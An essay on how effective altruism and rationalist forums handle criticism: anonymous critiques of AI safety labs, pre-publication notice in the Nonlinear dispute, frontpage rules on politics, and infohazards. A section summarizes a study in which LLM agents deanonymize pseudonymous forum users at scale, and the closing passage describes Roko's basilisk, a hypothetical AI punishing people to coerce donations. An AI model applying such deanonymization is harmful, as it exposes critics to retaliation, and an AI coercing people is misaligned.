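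Its best example was a pseudonymous essay entered in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. The essay warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and won nothing. Someone also listed reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried in a related comment, then deleted it after heavy downvoting. FTX collapsed in November 2022.

Very senior members of the movement emailed the group within about a week, and the group praised their willingness to discuss concrete actions. Other readers wanted more specifics. One asked for a single example of a high-quality deep critique that had not received proper consideration. Under a follow-up post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, one reader thought even the contest entry would have done more good if it had said plainly that crypto was bad, though another thought it had said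 so.

The essay proposed many reforms. Any that followed would be hard to credit to it alone, since the FTX collapse had already made many members more critical. ConcernedEAs didn't identify themselves afterwards. They expected to stay anonymous until somebody sent "costly signals" that deep criticism wouldn't damage a person's career, funding or social life.

Readers could judge much of the essay without knowing who wrote it. Anyone can check whether research on group intelligence favors diverse groups, or whether a movement's members mostly studied the same few subjects. But readers had to take the ten anonymous authors' word for what they had heard grantmakers say. The group offered to give more detail on request, as long as doing so wouldn't identify anyone.

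### Omega's critiques

Omega included two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience and one junior, along with others who had spent significant time in the San Francisco Bay Area community. They wrote that they would have liked to sign their work but thought it "professionally unwise". They also told readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain.

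Their spring 2023 critique of Redwood argued that the lab had too few experienced machine learning researchers and had produced little for its money. They had heard that Redwood dismissed several people after something went wrong in their lives, and that burnout was frequent. More than ten people had told them about pressure to conform or defer at Constellation.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, thanked the critics and shared many of their concerns, though he disagreed with parts of the post. He thought Redwood had produced too little research, in substantial part because of how he and his colleagues had organized and managed it. The person helping to run Constellation invited feedback by email, and a reader suggested an anonymous form instead. Another reader pointed out that Thomas hadn't addressed the charges about senior staff or conflicts of interest.

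The comments also improved the critique. One commenter called the claim about pressure to conform effectively meaningless, since every employer expects some conformity, and Omega added detail. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, wrote that Omega's way of judging research would make any ambitious program look bad early on. He also rated Redwood's chief technology officer above most people with doctorates in machine learning, and some of Omega's contributors changed their minds about him. Steinhardt could persuade people in a few sentences because readers knew who he was.

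In June Omega published the second of the *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, about Conjecture, which had raised roughly $10 million, mostly from venture capitalists. Omega called most of Conjecture's published research low-quality, said the company had grown too quickly, and questioned whether its chief executive, Connor Leahy, could be trusted. Omega also alleged that Conjecture had misrepresented itself to funders and to government, but gave no details because Omega's sources had asked for confidentiality.

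Conjecture's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and refused to answer it point by point. They objected that they couldn't respond to private conversations whose details Omega had hidden. They believed that most of the material came from confidential discussions with funders in August 2022, and that either someone had leaked them or an author had taken part in them. They also suspected that Omega was presenting disagreements about strategy as doubts about character. They offered to debate anyone publicly and asked Omega to rewrite the post as questions and answers.

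Omega replied that more than 90 percent of the post rested on public information and the authors' own impressions. The group kept the format but toned down the section on Leahy and removed two details that might have come from those discussions. It declined a debate for lack of time. A live debate would also have been difficult for people hiding their identities.

After publication, one reader worried that inexperienced job seekers would trust the post too much and not apply to Conjecture. Omega revised its advice to recommend most other AI safety organizations over Conjecture, and described the few people whom Conjecture might suit. It also urged readers to ask others about Conjecture and draw their own conclusions.

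### Does anonymity help or hurt?

Omega's critiques prompted other people to speak up. Under the Redwood post, someone wrote that an automated email had ended their contract there early and that staff hadn't answered their questions. After speaking to Redwood, this person attributed this to poor communication. In a thread on *Omega's Shortform*, Habryka disagreed strongly with both critiques but said he had been considering a post about his own substantial concerns about Conjecture. The anonymous group published first, even though Habryka ran LessWrong and had much less to fear than a junior researcher.

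Whether anonymity is a problem depends on what the writer is claiming. *The ethics of posting* gives the example of somebody on the anonymous message board 4chan who solved an open problem in combinatorics while discussing anime. Mathematicians accepted the proof and credited an anonymous poster. Readers can check a proof themselves. But if someone calls a statistical analysis nonsense and cites their authority as a professional statistician, readers need a reason to believe that they are one. A pseudonymous account with a good record can provide that reason, but a new account usually can't.

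Omega's most serious claims were hard to check in this way. One reader thought the authors were acting in good faith, but couldn't judge whether Conjecture had annoyed British policymakers, because the authors, their sources and the policymakers were all anonymous. Authors known for careful work could have asked readers to trust them. Omega's members may well have had such reputations, but couldn't use them while anonymous.

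*Against anonymous hit pieces* argued that people have traditionally had a right to face their accusers, and that unsigned attacks on someone's character, or unsigned calls for an organization to stop hiring, were an obvious means of abuse. It added that a malicious writer who wanted deniability would behave much as Omega had. A commenter pointed out that the post also came from a throwaway account. The commenter thought that if people felt they had to hide even to criticize an anonymous group, they must be more afraid than expected, which seemed to justify Omega's caution.

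Anonymity also changes how people treat the critic. Omega's nontechnical author, who had spent many weekends on the Conjecture post, was upset by the reaction and suspected that commenters would have phrased their comments differently if they had known who they were addressing.

### Could someone vouch for the critic?

*Against anonymous hit pieces* proposed a small panel of highly trusted people from different organizations. Anonymous critics would tell the panel who they were, and it would examine their credentials, funding and possible biases. Readers would then know, for example, that a critic was an experienced researcher and didn't work for a rival lab. Its author offered to go through such a check too.

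In a small field, though, even a few confirmed facts can help identify a critic. Suppose 400 people do technical AI safety research. If the panel confirms that a critic has over four years' experience, perhaps 100 remain. If it adds that the critic lives near San Francisco, perhaps 50 remain, and if it discloses that the critic once applied for a job at the lab in question, perhaps ten. The panel could publish only its overall verdict, but then readers would have to trust its judgment about which conflicts matter. Its members would probably also know the funders and employers whom the critics were afraid of.

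A named author can also publish the claims of unnamed people and take responsibility for checking them, as Ben Pace did with claims from former employees of Nonlinear, an AI safety organization. The accused can then respond to the author, though they still can't question the sources directly.

The EA Forum's moderators announced in a comment under *An update to our policies on revealing personal information* that they would reply to anonymous accusations that lack evidence or corroboration, warning readers that anyone could have written them. This takes moderators little effort and leaves the accusation up. It doesn't help a critic who has good evidence but can't show it without revealing who they are.

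### Can AI work out who wrote a post?

These arrangements all assume that a pseudonym hides its owner. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) found that language models can now often identify the person behind one.

The researchers tested 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the answers without exposing anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. They turned each user's posts into a profile, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web access to find the person. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 percent), named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

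The agent also tried to identify 33 scientists whose interviews about their work were published without their names. The researchers judged that it correctly identified nine, though they couldn't be certain.

In a larger test, the researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News users for the accounts that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the system set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, it found 45 percent of the accounts. An older method that didn't use language models found 0.1 percent. In another test, they split Reddit users' comment histories into two parts at least a year apart and treated the parts as different people. At the same accuracy, the system matched about a third of the pairs among 10,000 candidates.

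These rates probably overestimate how often careful critics would be identified. People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide, and their writing still reflects that after a few identifiers are removed. But the researchers used models from early 2026 and before, and newer ones are likely to be better at identifying writers.

Anonymous critics may be easier to identify in AI safety than on Hacker News because there are fewer candidates. When set so that 90 percent of its answers were right, Lermen and colleagues' system identified 68 percent of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. Many people in the field also publish under their own names, which provides plenty of writing to compare. But they share interests and vocabulary, so they may be harder to tell apart. A text by several people, like Omega's, mixes clues to their identities.

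People who write more are also easier to identify. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, the system matched 3 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A critic who keeps one pseudonym for years earns more trust from readers than one who creates an account for a single post, but is easier to trace.

Disguising one's style may not help much, because the system relied mainly on what people wrote about. If a critic has a model rewrite a post to hide their style, the EA Forum could also give the post an AI label, and LessWrong could automatically reject it unless the text is in an LLM content block.

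The EA Forum's ban on revealing names still prevents public exposure there, but it can't stop an employer or funder from running a search in private, and the critic might never learn why an application failed. In the first Hacker News test, about one in ten of the names the agent gave belonged to somebody else, so an employer acting on one could punish someone who hadn't written the criticism.

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit automated access to users' posts and restrict bulk downloads. This would slow down a search of a whole site more than a search for one critic, whose posts anyone can copy by hand. The EA Forum publishes everything written since December 2022 under a license that lets others reuse it, so tighter limits would conflict with that openness. The researchers doubt that AI companies can block such searches, because each step looks like an ordinary request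 to summarize or compare texts.

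## Should critics warn organizations before publishing?

Some forum regulars think critics should nearly always show an organization a draft before publishing, as Omega did with Conjecture. Others think this burdens critics too much and mainly helps the organizations being criticized.

### What the norm asks for

Jeff Kaufman, a longtime member of the effective altruism movement, argued for advance notice in *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023). Unless a critique is urgent, he wants critics to send the organization a draft and wait about a week, so that staff can post a reply as a comment when the critique appears. Critics don't have to accept changes or argue in private, and they may refuse repeated requests to delay publication. After readers objected, Kaufman added an exception for critics who fear retaliation, or who have had a bad experience with the organization and want no more contact.

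Neither forum requires critics to warn organizations before publishing. In spring 2025 the EA Forum's moderators encouraged critics to contact people before criticizing their work and to leave time for a reply, but said they wouldn't ban anyone or take down a post for skipping this. When a user asked whether skipping it would violate a norm, the moderator who had written the statement said no and changed the word "norm" to "practice". The advice applies to posts that could damage a reputation but not to critical comments, because almost nobody would see a comment posted a week late. Lizka Vaintrob, who wrote a guide for critics with template emails, pushes harder for notice when a post contains very personal information or something close to rumor.

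In 2023, Habryka said on LessWrong that Kaufman's post was the closest thing the community had to a norm and that it lacked widespread support. This is consistent with one reader's early count, which found that the post had 171 karma and 5 comments on the EA Forum, compared with 19 karma and 69 comments on LessWrong.

### What notice gains and costs

An outsider who writes about an organization's decisions usually lacks facts that its staff have. Kaufman wrote his post after a Forum user questioned a $1.6 million grant by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. The criticism read like a corruption exposé, but Founders Pledge replied quickly. Kaufman thinks many readers would have formed a wrong opinion without that reply, and says the critic agrees.

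A late reply misses many readers, particularly on the EA Forum, which keeps such disputes in a separate Community section. Suppose 1,000 people read a critique, 700 of them in the first two days, and only a fifth of those 700 return to it. If the organization replies on the third day, 560 people will have read only the accusation. Staff who want to avoid this have to drop other work and answer at once, perhaps over a weekend. Kaufman gives a critique of the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, as a good example. Its author sent the institute a draft in advance, and the institute published a detailed reply at the same time as the critique.

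Giving notice can also be quick. Elizabeth, a critic who had been wary of the norm, tried it with a post that mentioned many people and organizations. Of 14 attempts to reach someone, 10 got a reply by the start of the next day, and more than half of those replies came within a few hours. Elizabeth expected this to be faster than usual. Corrections also took less work than they would have in a finished post, because the draft was still rough.

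Organizations often send their comments late, after the critic, usually unpaid, has polished every sentence. The critic then has to rewrite the post or start a long email argument, and Vaintrob knows of several critics who got stuck in one. She warned that an open-ended delay can become a silent veto. Kaufman admitted that some people lose the will to publish if they have to wait, and that the norm probably keeps a few good posts off the forums.

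The exceptions help less than they seem to. One commenter on the moderators' statement pointed out that critics look lazy if they say that giving notice would have stopped them from writing, and make a second accusation if they say they feared retaliation. Another commenter expected arguments about whether a critic had given enough notice to crowd out arguments about whether the critic was right, and feared that readers would be stricter with critics of well-liked organizations.

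Whether critics should warn an organization depends largely on how it behaves once it has the draft. One commenter under Kaufman's post would write to GiveWell first, because it had answered past critics with detailed replies and cash prizes. The same person wouldn't write to CEA, which they said had once violated a critic's request for confidentiality to prepare a hostile reply. Newcomers don't know these histories. A pseudonymous critic can send the draft from a throwaway address, but the organization then has a week to work out who wrote it before the public knows about the dispute.

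### The Nonlinear dispute

In early 2023 Ben Pace was screening visitors to Lightcone's offices when two founders of Nonlinear, a small AI safety organization, applied to visit. People he consulted told him about former employees who felt mistreated and were afraid to speak. He investigated, and on September 7 he published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. In it, two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe, described very low pay, isolation while they traveled and lived with the founders, and threats that kept them quiet. Pace said at the top that he had looked for negative information and hadn't tried to give a balanced picture.

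The investigation had taken about six months. The founders had about three days to answer it, according to later reconstructions by Kaufman and others:

- About three days before publication, Pace sent them an overview of the claims. He then spoke to them for three hours.
- With 21 hours left, they first saw the draft, which contained accusations missing from the overview.
- On the last day Spencer Greenberg, a longtime member of the community, read a copy and warned Pace that parts were false. Pace corrected some of them.
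- Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted one more claim. Lightcone decided it was too late to change the text.

The founders had asked for a week to gather evidence. When Lightcone refused, one of them wrote that they would sue Pace and Lightcone for libel and seek "the maximum damages permitted by law". They later said they had meant to sue only if Pace published without seeing their evidence. As of December, they had not sued.

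Habryka, who supported Pace, thought a week's delay would put the sources at risk. The founders would have the text before the public did, so a source who came under pressure that week would have nothing to show an employer or a friend. He took the libel threat as intimidation and doubted the founders' case was as strong as they claimed. He also thought that requests to wait a week or show someone a draft sound reasonable one at a time, but together stop most people from reporting abuse. He had kept his own concerns about FTX largely to himself before it collapsed, and considered this one of the worst mistakes of his career.

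Habryka estimated that Pace would have lost about 40 hours of productive work by waiting, because people can't concentrate on much else while they wait. By his own count, Lightcone's staff had already spent close to 1,000 hours on the report, so the delay would have added about 4 percent. A commenter suggested that Pace could have waited without reading the founders' messages, so that readers would at least get both sides together. Habryka replied that the founders' email had demanded changes to the post, so more time to reply wouldn't have satisfied them.

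### Would a week have changed anything?

The founders published their rebuttal, *Nonlinear's Evidence*, on December 12, with an appendix of about 200 pages. They accused Pace of relying on two of their 21 employees and refusing to look at their documents.

A week would have been enough to check some of the claims the founders disputed. Pace's report listed about seven employees and interns, a number he could have confirmed with one email. It described Chloe's pay as a verbal agreement, but the founders produced a written contract. It also included Alice's account of going without vegan food while she was sick. The founders said they had bought her some and had more in the house, but Alice denied receiving the burgers they mentioned. Messages from the time might have narrowed that disagreement.

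Only five people were present for most of the disputed events. A law student who had never heard of either organization read both accounts that December and pointed out that Lightcone had left three of the five almost entirely out of its research until the last days. Pace could not learn much more about what had happened in the house by talking to other people.

Waiting probably wouldn't have changed Pace's main conclusion, though. He mainly objected that the founders had frightened former employees into silence. The founders agree that one of them told Alice to stop criticizing her, and warned that if she had to tell her own side, it would end Alice's career. They consider this a fair warning to someone spreading falsehoods, while Pace considers it a threat, and contracts or bank records can't settle which it was. The rebuttal attacked Alice's credibility at great length, which makes the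 sources' fears easier to understand, although the founders said Pace had left them no choice.

The founders' rebuttal took three months, so they also could not have finished it in a week. Kaufman's solution was for Pace to first ask them for evidence on the points they thought were most clearly wrong. If they couldn't produce good evidence in a few days, Pace could reasonably have assumed they were bluffing.

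Kaufman didn't think his norm applied here, since he had meant it for critics on neutral or friendly terms with an organization. He still concluded that Pace should have waited. Pace was learning of errors up to the last hours, and two days before publication he had told the founders that he expected them to be able to prove some of their points. Kaufman thought that someone reporting events they didn't witness should at least share the list of claims, because some are very likely to be wrong. He thought people describing their own mistreatment could reasonably publish without asking anyone. He also defended the libel threat in this case, though he would be sad to see such threats become common, because many true reports of abuse are hard to prove in court.

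A post soon criticized Lightcone's own handling of the case. Habryka remarked that he and Pace hadn't seen it in advance and could have corrected at least one or two claims if they had. He asked readers to wait a week or two for more evidence. Someone asked whether he had meant to echo Nonlinear's earlier request, which he had turned down.

### Later cases

In mid-2024 Habryka wrote on LessWrong that the AI company Anthropic had asked some employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and to keep those agreements secret. He said he knew this from private information he couldn't share. Within about a week Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered in the same thread. He confirmed that the company had routinely put such terms in severance agreements, said it was removing them, and told people who had signed that they were free to say so. He added that Anthropic had never tied the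 terms to employees' vested equity.

With advance notice, that last point could have appeared beside the accusation from the start. But a week's warning would have given the company time to work out which former employees might have talked, when those employees were still bound by the agreements. Anthropic had senior people who could reply quickly, and it had much less to lose from a few days of bad publicity than Nonlinear did.

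Smaller critics have had trouble working out what the EA Forum expects of them. In February 2025 Vetted Causes, a group that reviews charities, asked the Forum for guidance on contacting charities before publishing and explained its concerns. In April it asked again, about keeping to a timeline that a charity hadn't objected to. The moderators offer to contact an organization on a critic's behalf, which could help. They are also willing to collect the organization's comments on a draft and publish them with it.

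### Journalists and security researchers

People on both sides of the Nonlinear dispute appealed to journalism. Reporters normally ask the people they accuse to respond to the main claims, and they print the response, but they rarely share the draft. Kaufman's norm therefore holds unpaid forum users to a stricter standard than newspapers hold their staff. The EA Forum's moderators cited the right of reply, which is part of the constitution in Brazil. Three journalists considered a case like Pace's but didn't settle the matter, and one of Habryka's employees counted two of them as saying, more or less, that it was complicated.

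A newspaper also controls where the reply goes. In *I Was Falsely Accused of Censorship in The Free Press*, Renée DiResta describes arguing with that outlet's editors over a reply to one of its articles. She says they cut sentences of opinion, then published the letter as a link halfway down the page without clearly labeling it as a reply. On the forums, an accused organization can post whatever the site's rules allow directly under the critique, which makes advance notice less necessary. On the other hand, a newspaper has lawyers and can survive a lawsuit. Habryka thought Lightcone, with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year, could afford one too, but someone criticizing a lab in their spare time usually can't.

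Coordinated disclosure in computer security is a better model for dealing with delay. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. Security researchers adopted deadlines partly because companies could otherwise ignore reports indefinitely. A forum critic can likewise name the publication date in the first email and offer to read one round of corrections.

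The comparison with software flaws fails because delaying a report of a flaw temporarily protects people who haven't updated from criminals, while delaying a report that an employer mistreats its staff leaves the next applicant unprotected. A software maker can also fix a flaw before it becomes public, whereas an organization can correct a spreadsheet in a week but can't undo what it did to someone last year. And a researcher can usually demonstrate a flaw on a computer, while a critic who depends on frightened witnesses may be unable to prove the claim without exposing them.

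### When the case for notice is strong

The last two rows adjust the ones above because the same critique can do far more damage to a three-person group than to a company with a press office.

| Type of critique | Case for notice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Public claims, such as an organization's published arguments | Weak | Readers can check the source themselves, and the organization can answer in the comments |
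| Research quality | Moderate | The authors can often clear up a misreading quickly, but a public discussion of the work may help readers more |
| Private conduct, reported by an outsider | Strong, if the sources are safe | The accused may hold the only documents that could show a claim is wrong |
| Private conduct, reported by the person it happened to | Weak | The writer knows what happened and may face retaliation |
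| Small target | Stronger | A few people have to drop everything to reply, and an unanswered error can end their funding |
| Large target | Weaker | Staff can reply within days, and the organization has more power to put pressure on a critic |

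## Why are politics and community disputes kept off the front page?

Most visitors may never see a careful post criticizing an organization, even if the critic gave the organization fair notice. LessWrong keeps news, partisan politics and discussion of its own community off the frontpage. The EA Forum does the same with appeals for political candidates. Since 2023 it has also put posts about the effective altruism community in a separate section, where many criticisms of the movement's institutions end up.

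### How advice became a rule

LessWrong's caution about politics goes back to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. Yudkowsky thinks people argue about politics as if their lives were at stake because, for their distant ancestors, being on the wrong side could be fatal. Once they have picked a side, they treat arguments as soldiers, defending every one that supports it and attacking every one that opposes it. His example of bringing in politics needlessly is a standard puzzle from AI research: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans aren't, and Nixon is both, so is Nixon a pacifist? A neutral subject would have worked just as well, and the political one might make a Republican student wonder whether they are welcome in the field.

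Yudkowsky advised people making a point about science or reasoning to avoid examples from current politics if they can. For points about politics itself, he suggested using Louis XVI as an example. He said he wasn't asking anyone to be apolitical. In his view, someone whose topic really is attempts to ban evolution from schools should go ahead, but without blaming the whole Republican Party.

Ten years later, the team relaunching the site used the essay to support a broader request. In LessWrong's *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines* (2017), they asked users to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum on the frontpage, and quoted Yudkowsky's line that politics is a terrible domain in which to learn rationality. They added that political posts spread fast and crowd out other subjects, that plenty of people discuss politics elsewhere, and that most political posts lose their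 interest within weeks. The guidelines also discouraged talk about the LessWrong community itself. The team didn't want LessWrong to become like a school honor society the physicist Richard Feynman once joined, whose members spent their meetings discussing who else was worthy to join.

Before the 2020 US election, LessWrong's moderators went further, saying in *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* that they would minimize the visibility of political discussion, especially about the presidency. They worried that if a forum becomes known for politics, people who came for something else will leave or face harassment.

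### What timeless means on LessWrong

According to LessWrong's FAQ, a frontpage post must be broadly relevant to the site's main interests, timeless (not about recent events), and written to explain, not persuade. Everything else stays on the author's personal blog, where people may write about almost anything. The moderators choose curated posts only from the frontpage and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, so a post on a personal blog doesn't reach that audience either.

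For example, a post reporting that an AI company broke a safety promise last week would fail the second test, and a post urging readers to boycott the company would fail the third. The same writer could probably reach the front page by explaining why companies' voluntary promises tend to fail, with last week's case as one of several examples. This favors general arguments over accusations, which is reasonable for a site that wants people to read its posts years later, but general arguments depend on someone reporting the particular cases first.

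The moderators haven't always agreed about the test. One moderator said that Habryka and Ruby wanted to judge posts by timelessness alone, but that moderator thought the rule against politics was too important to give up in practice. They have also made exceptions. During the pandemic, a moderator let the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's Covid updates bypass the guidelines because the news was urgent, although a reader complained that Mowshowitz had called New York's mayor the "second-worst person" in one of them. If a thread on a personal blog becomes especially controversial or political, the team sometimes hides its comments from the homepage's feed of recent discussion, partly so that newcomers don't see them first.

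Habryka has since said that the team stopped discouraging posts about US politics some years ago, as politics came to matter more to what users were trying to do. The team still keeps such posts off the frontpage unless the author tries hard to be timeless and nonpartisan. One user asked Habryka to hide his party preference because supporters of the other party might leave and the site might become partisan. Habryka refused because he thought moderators should be open about their views and try hard to be fair.

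### The EA Forum's Community section

In February 2023 the EA Forum began a test that moved posts about the movement itself from the main list to a Community section further down the same page. The section covers posts that matter mainly because of the EA community rather than a field of research or practical work. It showed three posts at first and later five. Comments on these posts were also removed from the feed of recent discussion. Moderators and their helpers apply the Community tag, and other users can't remove it because staff worried that people would try to keep their own posts out of the section.

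In the preceding months, FTX had collapsed, and over the winter users had argued about the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue, and about an old email on race for which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had apologized. Arepo (2025), who criticized the section in *The 'community' tag is problematic*, remembered it as a way to separate out posts about FTX.

Lizka Vaintrob, who had worked on the change, disagreed. Users had been complaining for over a year that the Forum fixated on certain discussions, and staff had reduced the weight of community posts for new and logged-out visitors in June 2022, before FTX collapsed. Another longtime member pointed out that community posts had been on a separate page in 2019. A former moderator had already raised the same objection, and Arepo had conceded that the memory about FTX was probably wrong. But Arepo still thought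 that the section had arrived during a run of controversies and had served to play them down. The idea was older than the scandals, though they probably made it more urgent.

### Why everybody's subject wins the vote

The staff's main argument was that community posts collect more votes even if readers value them less, because nearly every user has an opinion about the community but few can judge a paper on biosecurity. All ten of the highest-karma posts of 2022 were community posts, although such posts received less than a third of all karma that year.

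Suppose a forum has 1,000 readers, 200 in each of five fields, and every vote counts for one point. Each field has a new technical post that 40% of that field's readers upvote, so each post gets 80 points. A post about a community quarrel interests everyone a little, and 10% of all readers upvote it, so it gets 100 points. It ranks above all five technical posts, though each of them pleased four times as large a share of its audience. Because it is at the top, more people see it, and it collects still more votes.

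Karma can also affect what authors think readers care about. Vaintrob and a colleague imagined someone who posts about a problem with randomized trials and gets a few questions, then posts about the Forum's font and gets a lot of karma. That person may conclude that readers care more about fonts.

Some users replied that popularity is useful information, since a high score shows that a post is interesting and easy to follow. One asked what entitled the staff to decide which posts were more important. The staff's argument doesn't depend on deciding that, because vote totals favor broad subjects whatever people value. But when the EA Forum team proposed the test, it admitted that several of its members thought users should read a bit less about the community, and worried that this view was biasing them.

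### What happened to readership

Lizka Vaintrob, Agnes Stenlund and colleagues (2023) reported in *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)* that engagement with Community posts fell 8% from the previous month during the test. Engagement with the whole Forum fell 7%, so Community posts' share of engagement hardly changed.

The team took this as a sign that the section wasn't burying important conversations. A thread about a *Time* article on sexual harassment in the movement had 159 comments, and Community posts were still consistently among the most viewed. One reader saw a tension, because people liked the change for saving them from discussions they regretted joining, yet apparently spent about as much time on them. Another pointed out that comparing one month with the next can't show what caused a change. Showing the new layout to a random half of users would have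 been better.

In a survey with 45 responses, 73% rated the change above the midpoint of a seven-point scale and 16% rated it below. The team kept the section and collapsed it by default, so visitors see only its heading until they click. The March figures predate the collapse, which seems more likely to have reduced readership.

That July, Vaintrob thought engagement with Community posts had probably fallen, though there was also less news to discuss. Growth in total hours spent on the Forum had stalled, and Vaintrob couldn't say why. Discussions seemed healthier, and downvotes made up a smaller share of votes. One user didn't see this as strong evidence that the section had helped, because the bad months before it might only have reflected the scandals at the time.

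### Who decides what counts as community?

In August 2025 Arepo listed 18 recent posts, eight of which had the tag, and asked readers to guess which ones. A retrospective on a conference in Santiago had it, but a reflection on one in London didn't. Other tagged posts included one on improving organizations' boards and a working document on how Anthropic might have sped up AI development or diluted policy efforts, although Anthropic's effect on AI policy matters to many people outside the movement. A post by someone enthusiastic about programs that train AI safety researchers stayed in the main list.

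Another user, Vaidehi Agarwalla, gave a similar pair of examples. An opinion piece arguing that the field was attracting too many researchers got the tag, while a post by an Open Philanthropy grantmaker calling for more people to enter it did not. Arepo suspected that posts by CEA's staff and their close supporters get the tag less often.

The examples don't prove that. Nick Laing pointed out that Arepo had picked hard cases, and once people drew attention to the post that prompted the complaint, moderators tagged it. Someone could test the suspicion by taking a year of posts about AI safety organizations, hiding the authors' names, and asking outsiders to sort them by the published definition. If moderators had tagged critical posts more often than the outsiders did, Arepo would have a strong case.

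Even a fair moderator would put a lot of criticism in the section, since criticism of effective altruism is often about its organizations and leaders. Vaintrob and colleagues considered leaving organizations' updates in the main list, but decided against it because posts criticizing those organizations would then be less visible than the updates. But in 2025 Arepo found that the regular digest of organization updates was outside the section.

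Staff don't think the Community section demotes posts. One staff member who makes these decisions said that fewer Community posts appear each day, so each stays visible for longer and some might even get more readers. Another agreed, but said that newcomers would be less likely to see them and that this was intentional. That is sensible for newcomers who came to read about malaria, but those about to apply to an AI safety organization have more reason to want the criticism posted there and are less likely to know where it is.

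Users proposed several ways to take the decision away from staff. Arepo wanted ordinary users to vote on the tag. Another user, Jason, feared that people would spare posts they liked, and preferred stewards who were independent of CEA. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a language model with published instructions, which anyone could check for bias. Will Aldred, a moderator, replied that the team had tried language models for tagging but found none accurate enough to rely on.

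### Elections and AI laws

The EA Forum's written policy on politics allows frontpage posts on policy issues directly connected to the movement's main causes and on general methods for evaluating candidates. Posts for or against particular candidates stay on personal blogs, though the policy allows exceptions. Its hypothetical example is a "Destroy Human Civilization" party leading the polls in a country with nuclear weapons.

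On the day of the 2024 US election, Matthew Rendall compared the presidential candidates on five issues, including AI governance and nuclear war, and urged readers to vote for one of the candidates. The post had 23 karma after an hour, but it began to attract less attention after moderators moved it to personal blog. In *Politics and the EA Forum*, Rendall (2024) objected that the election would probably affect the movement's causes more than anything else that year.

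One commenter, lilly, thought the moderators were holding politics to a higher standard than other subjects, since they had let the quarrel over Nonlinear onto the frontpage. Neel Nanda agreed that this was inconsistent, but wanted such quarrels to be less visible too. Other users said that political threads on the Forum had mostly been civil. One defender of the policy thought the policy was the reason, and expected outsiders to bring their political battles to the Forum if it changed.

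Jason also gave two practical reasons for keeping the rule. The Forum's parent organization was a tax-exempt charity, so US law limited its involvement in election campaigns, and letting moderators choose which candidates to feature might be legally risky. Most posts would also favor the same party, but people working on AI policy have to deal with whoever wins.

By late 2025, it had become harder to discuss AI laws without discussing candidates. In October, Eric Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Bores, a New York state legislator, had championed the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and was running for Congress. Neyman called his campaign one of the best donation opportunities he had ever encountered. *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, about a candidate in California, followed two days later. Leading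 the Future, a political group opposed to such laws, then made Bores its top target. The group had spent about $2.5 million on advertisements against him by April 2026, according to *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*.

Both sites' rules assign these appeals to personal blogs because they ask for money for a named candidate. The rules didn't stop people from posting them, and the April update also went out in the podcast feed LessWrong (Curated & Popular). Political posts can be popular with LessWrong's voters. *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (December 2025) earned 149 karma and *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026) earned 135.

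Supporters of Bores argued that the campaign couldn't be separated from the policy. *Consider supporting Alex Bores* says that other politicians would be less likely to regulate AI if they saw the industry end his career. If so, readers who see only the arguments about a bill's contents miss much of what decides whether it passes. Years earlier, a LessWrong commenter made a more general point. People on the site discuss how a superintelligent AI should weigh everybody's values, which involves something like a vote, and the commenter found it odd to expect such a discussion never to become political.

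The distinction between issues and candidates also affects which criticism can appear on the EA Forum's frontpage. A post arguing that an AI bill is badly drafted can appear there, but moderators have two reasons to move a post arguing that AI safety donors are damaging their cause by backing particular candidates, because it is about both elections and the community.

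## What is considered too dangerous to post?

Posts about elections lose most of their readers but stay online. Moderators on both forums will remove a post if they think it could do serious harm. The forums' written rules on this are very short, so authors mostly decide for themselves what is too dangerous to post.

### Harm to readers, help to attackers and faster AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard, or infohazard, as a risk that true information will cause harm, or help somebody cause it, if it spreads. Three of the many types he lists matter most on these forums:

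- Harm to the reader. Bostrom's example is a dying mother who might hear that her son has been killed.
- Help to an attacker, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- Progress that gives people dangerous new abilities even if nobody means any harm. Bostrom's example is the physics that led to the atomic bomb. A cheaper way to train powerful AI would also count.

An author can cause these harms without publishing technical details, because a general idea is sometimes enough for a skilled person to work out the rest. Bostrom also thinks it can be risky to discuss something already in print, because an attacker has many methods to choose from and the discussion shows which ones experts fear.

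Using the word "infohazard" for all of this causes confusion. Yudkowsky objected to the practice in the title of a 2022 post, *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. Some writers now use "exfohazard" for information that endangers people other than the reader. The difference matters to moderators because a warning label lets readers decide whether to risk being upset, but it doesn't protect other people if a reader builds a weapon.

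### The deletion of Roko's post

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future AI built to serve human values might punish people who had known about the dangers of AI but hadn't given all their spare money to reducing them. Fear of this punishment would make people give more now. The AI would mainly target people who had thought about the argument, so reading it supposedly put the reader at risk. Roko concluded that nobody should build that kind of AI. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

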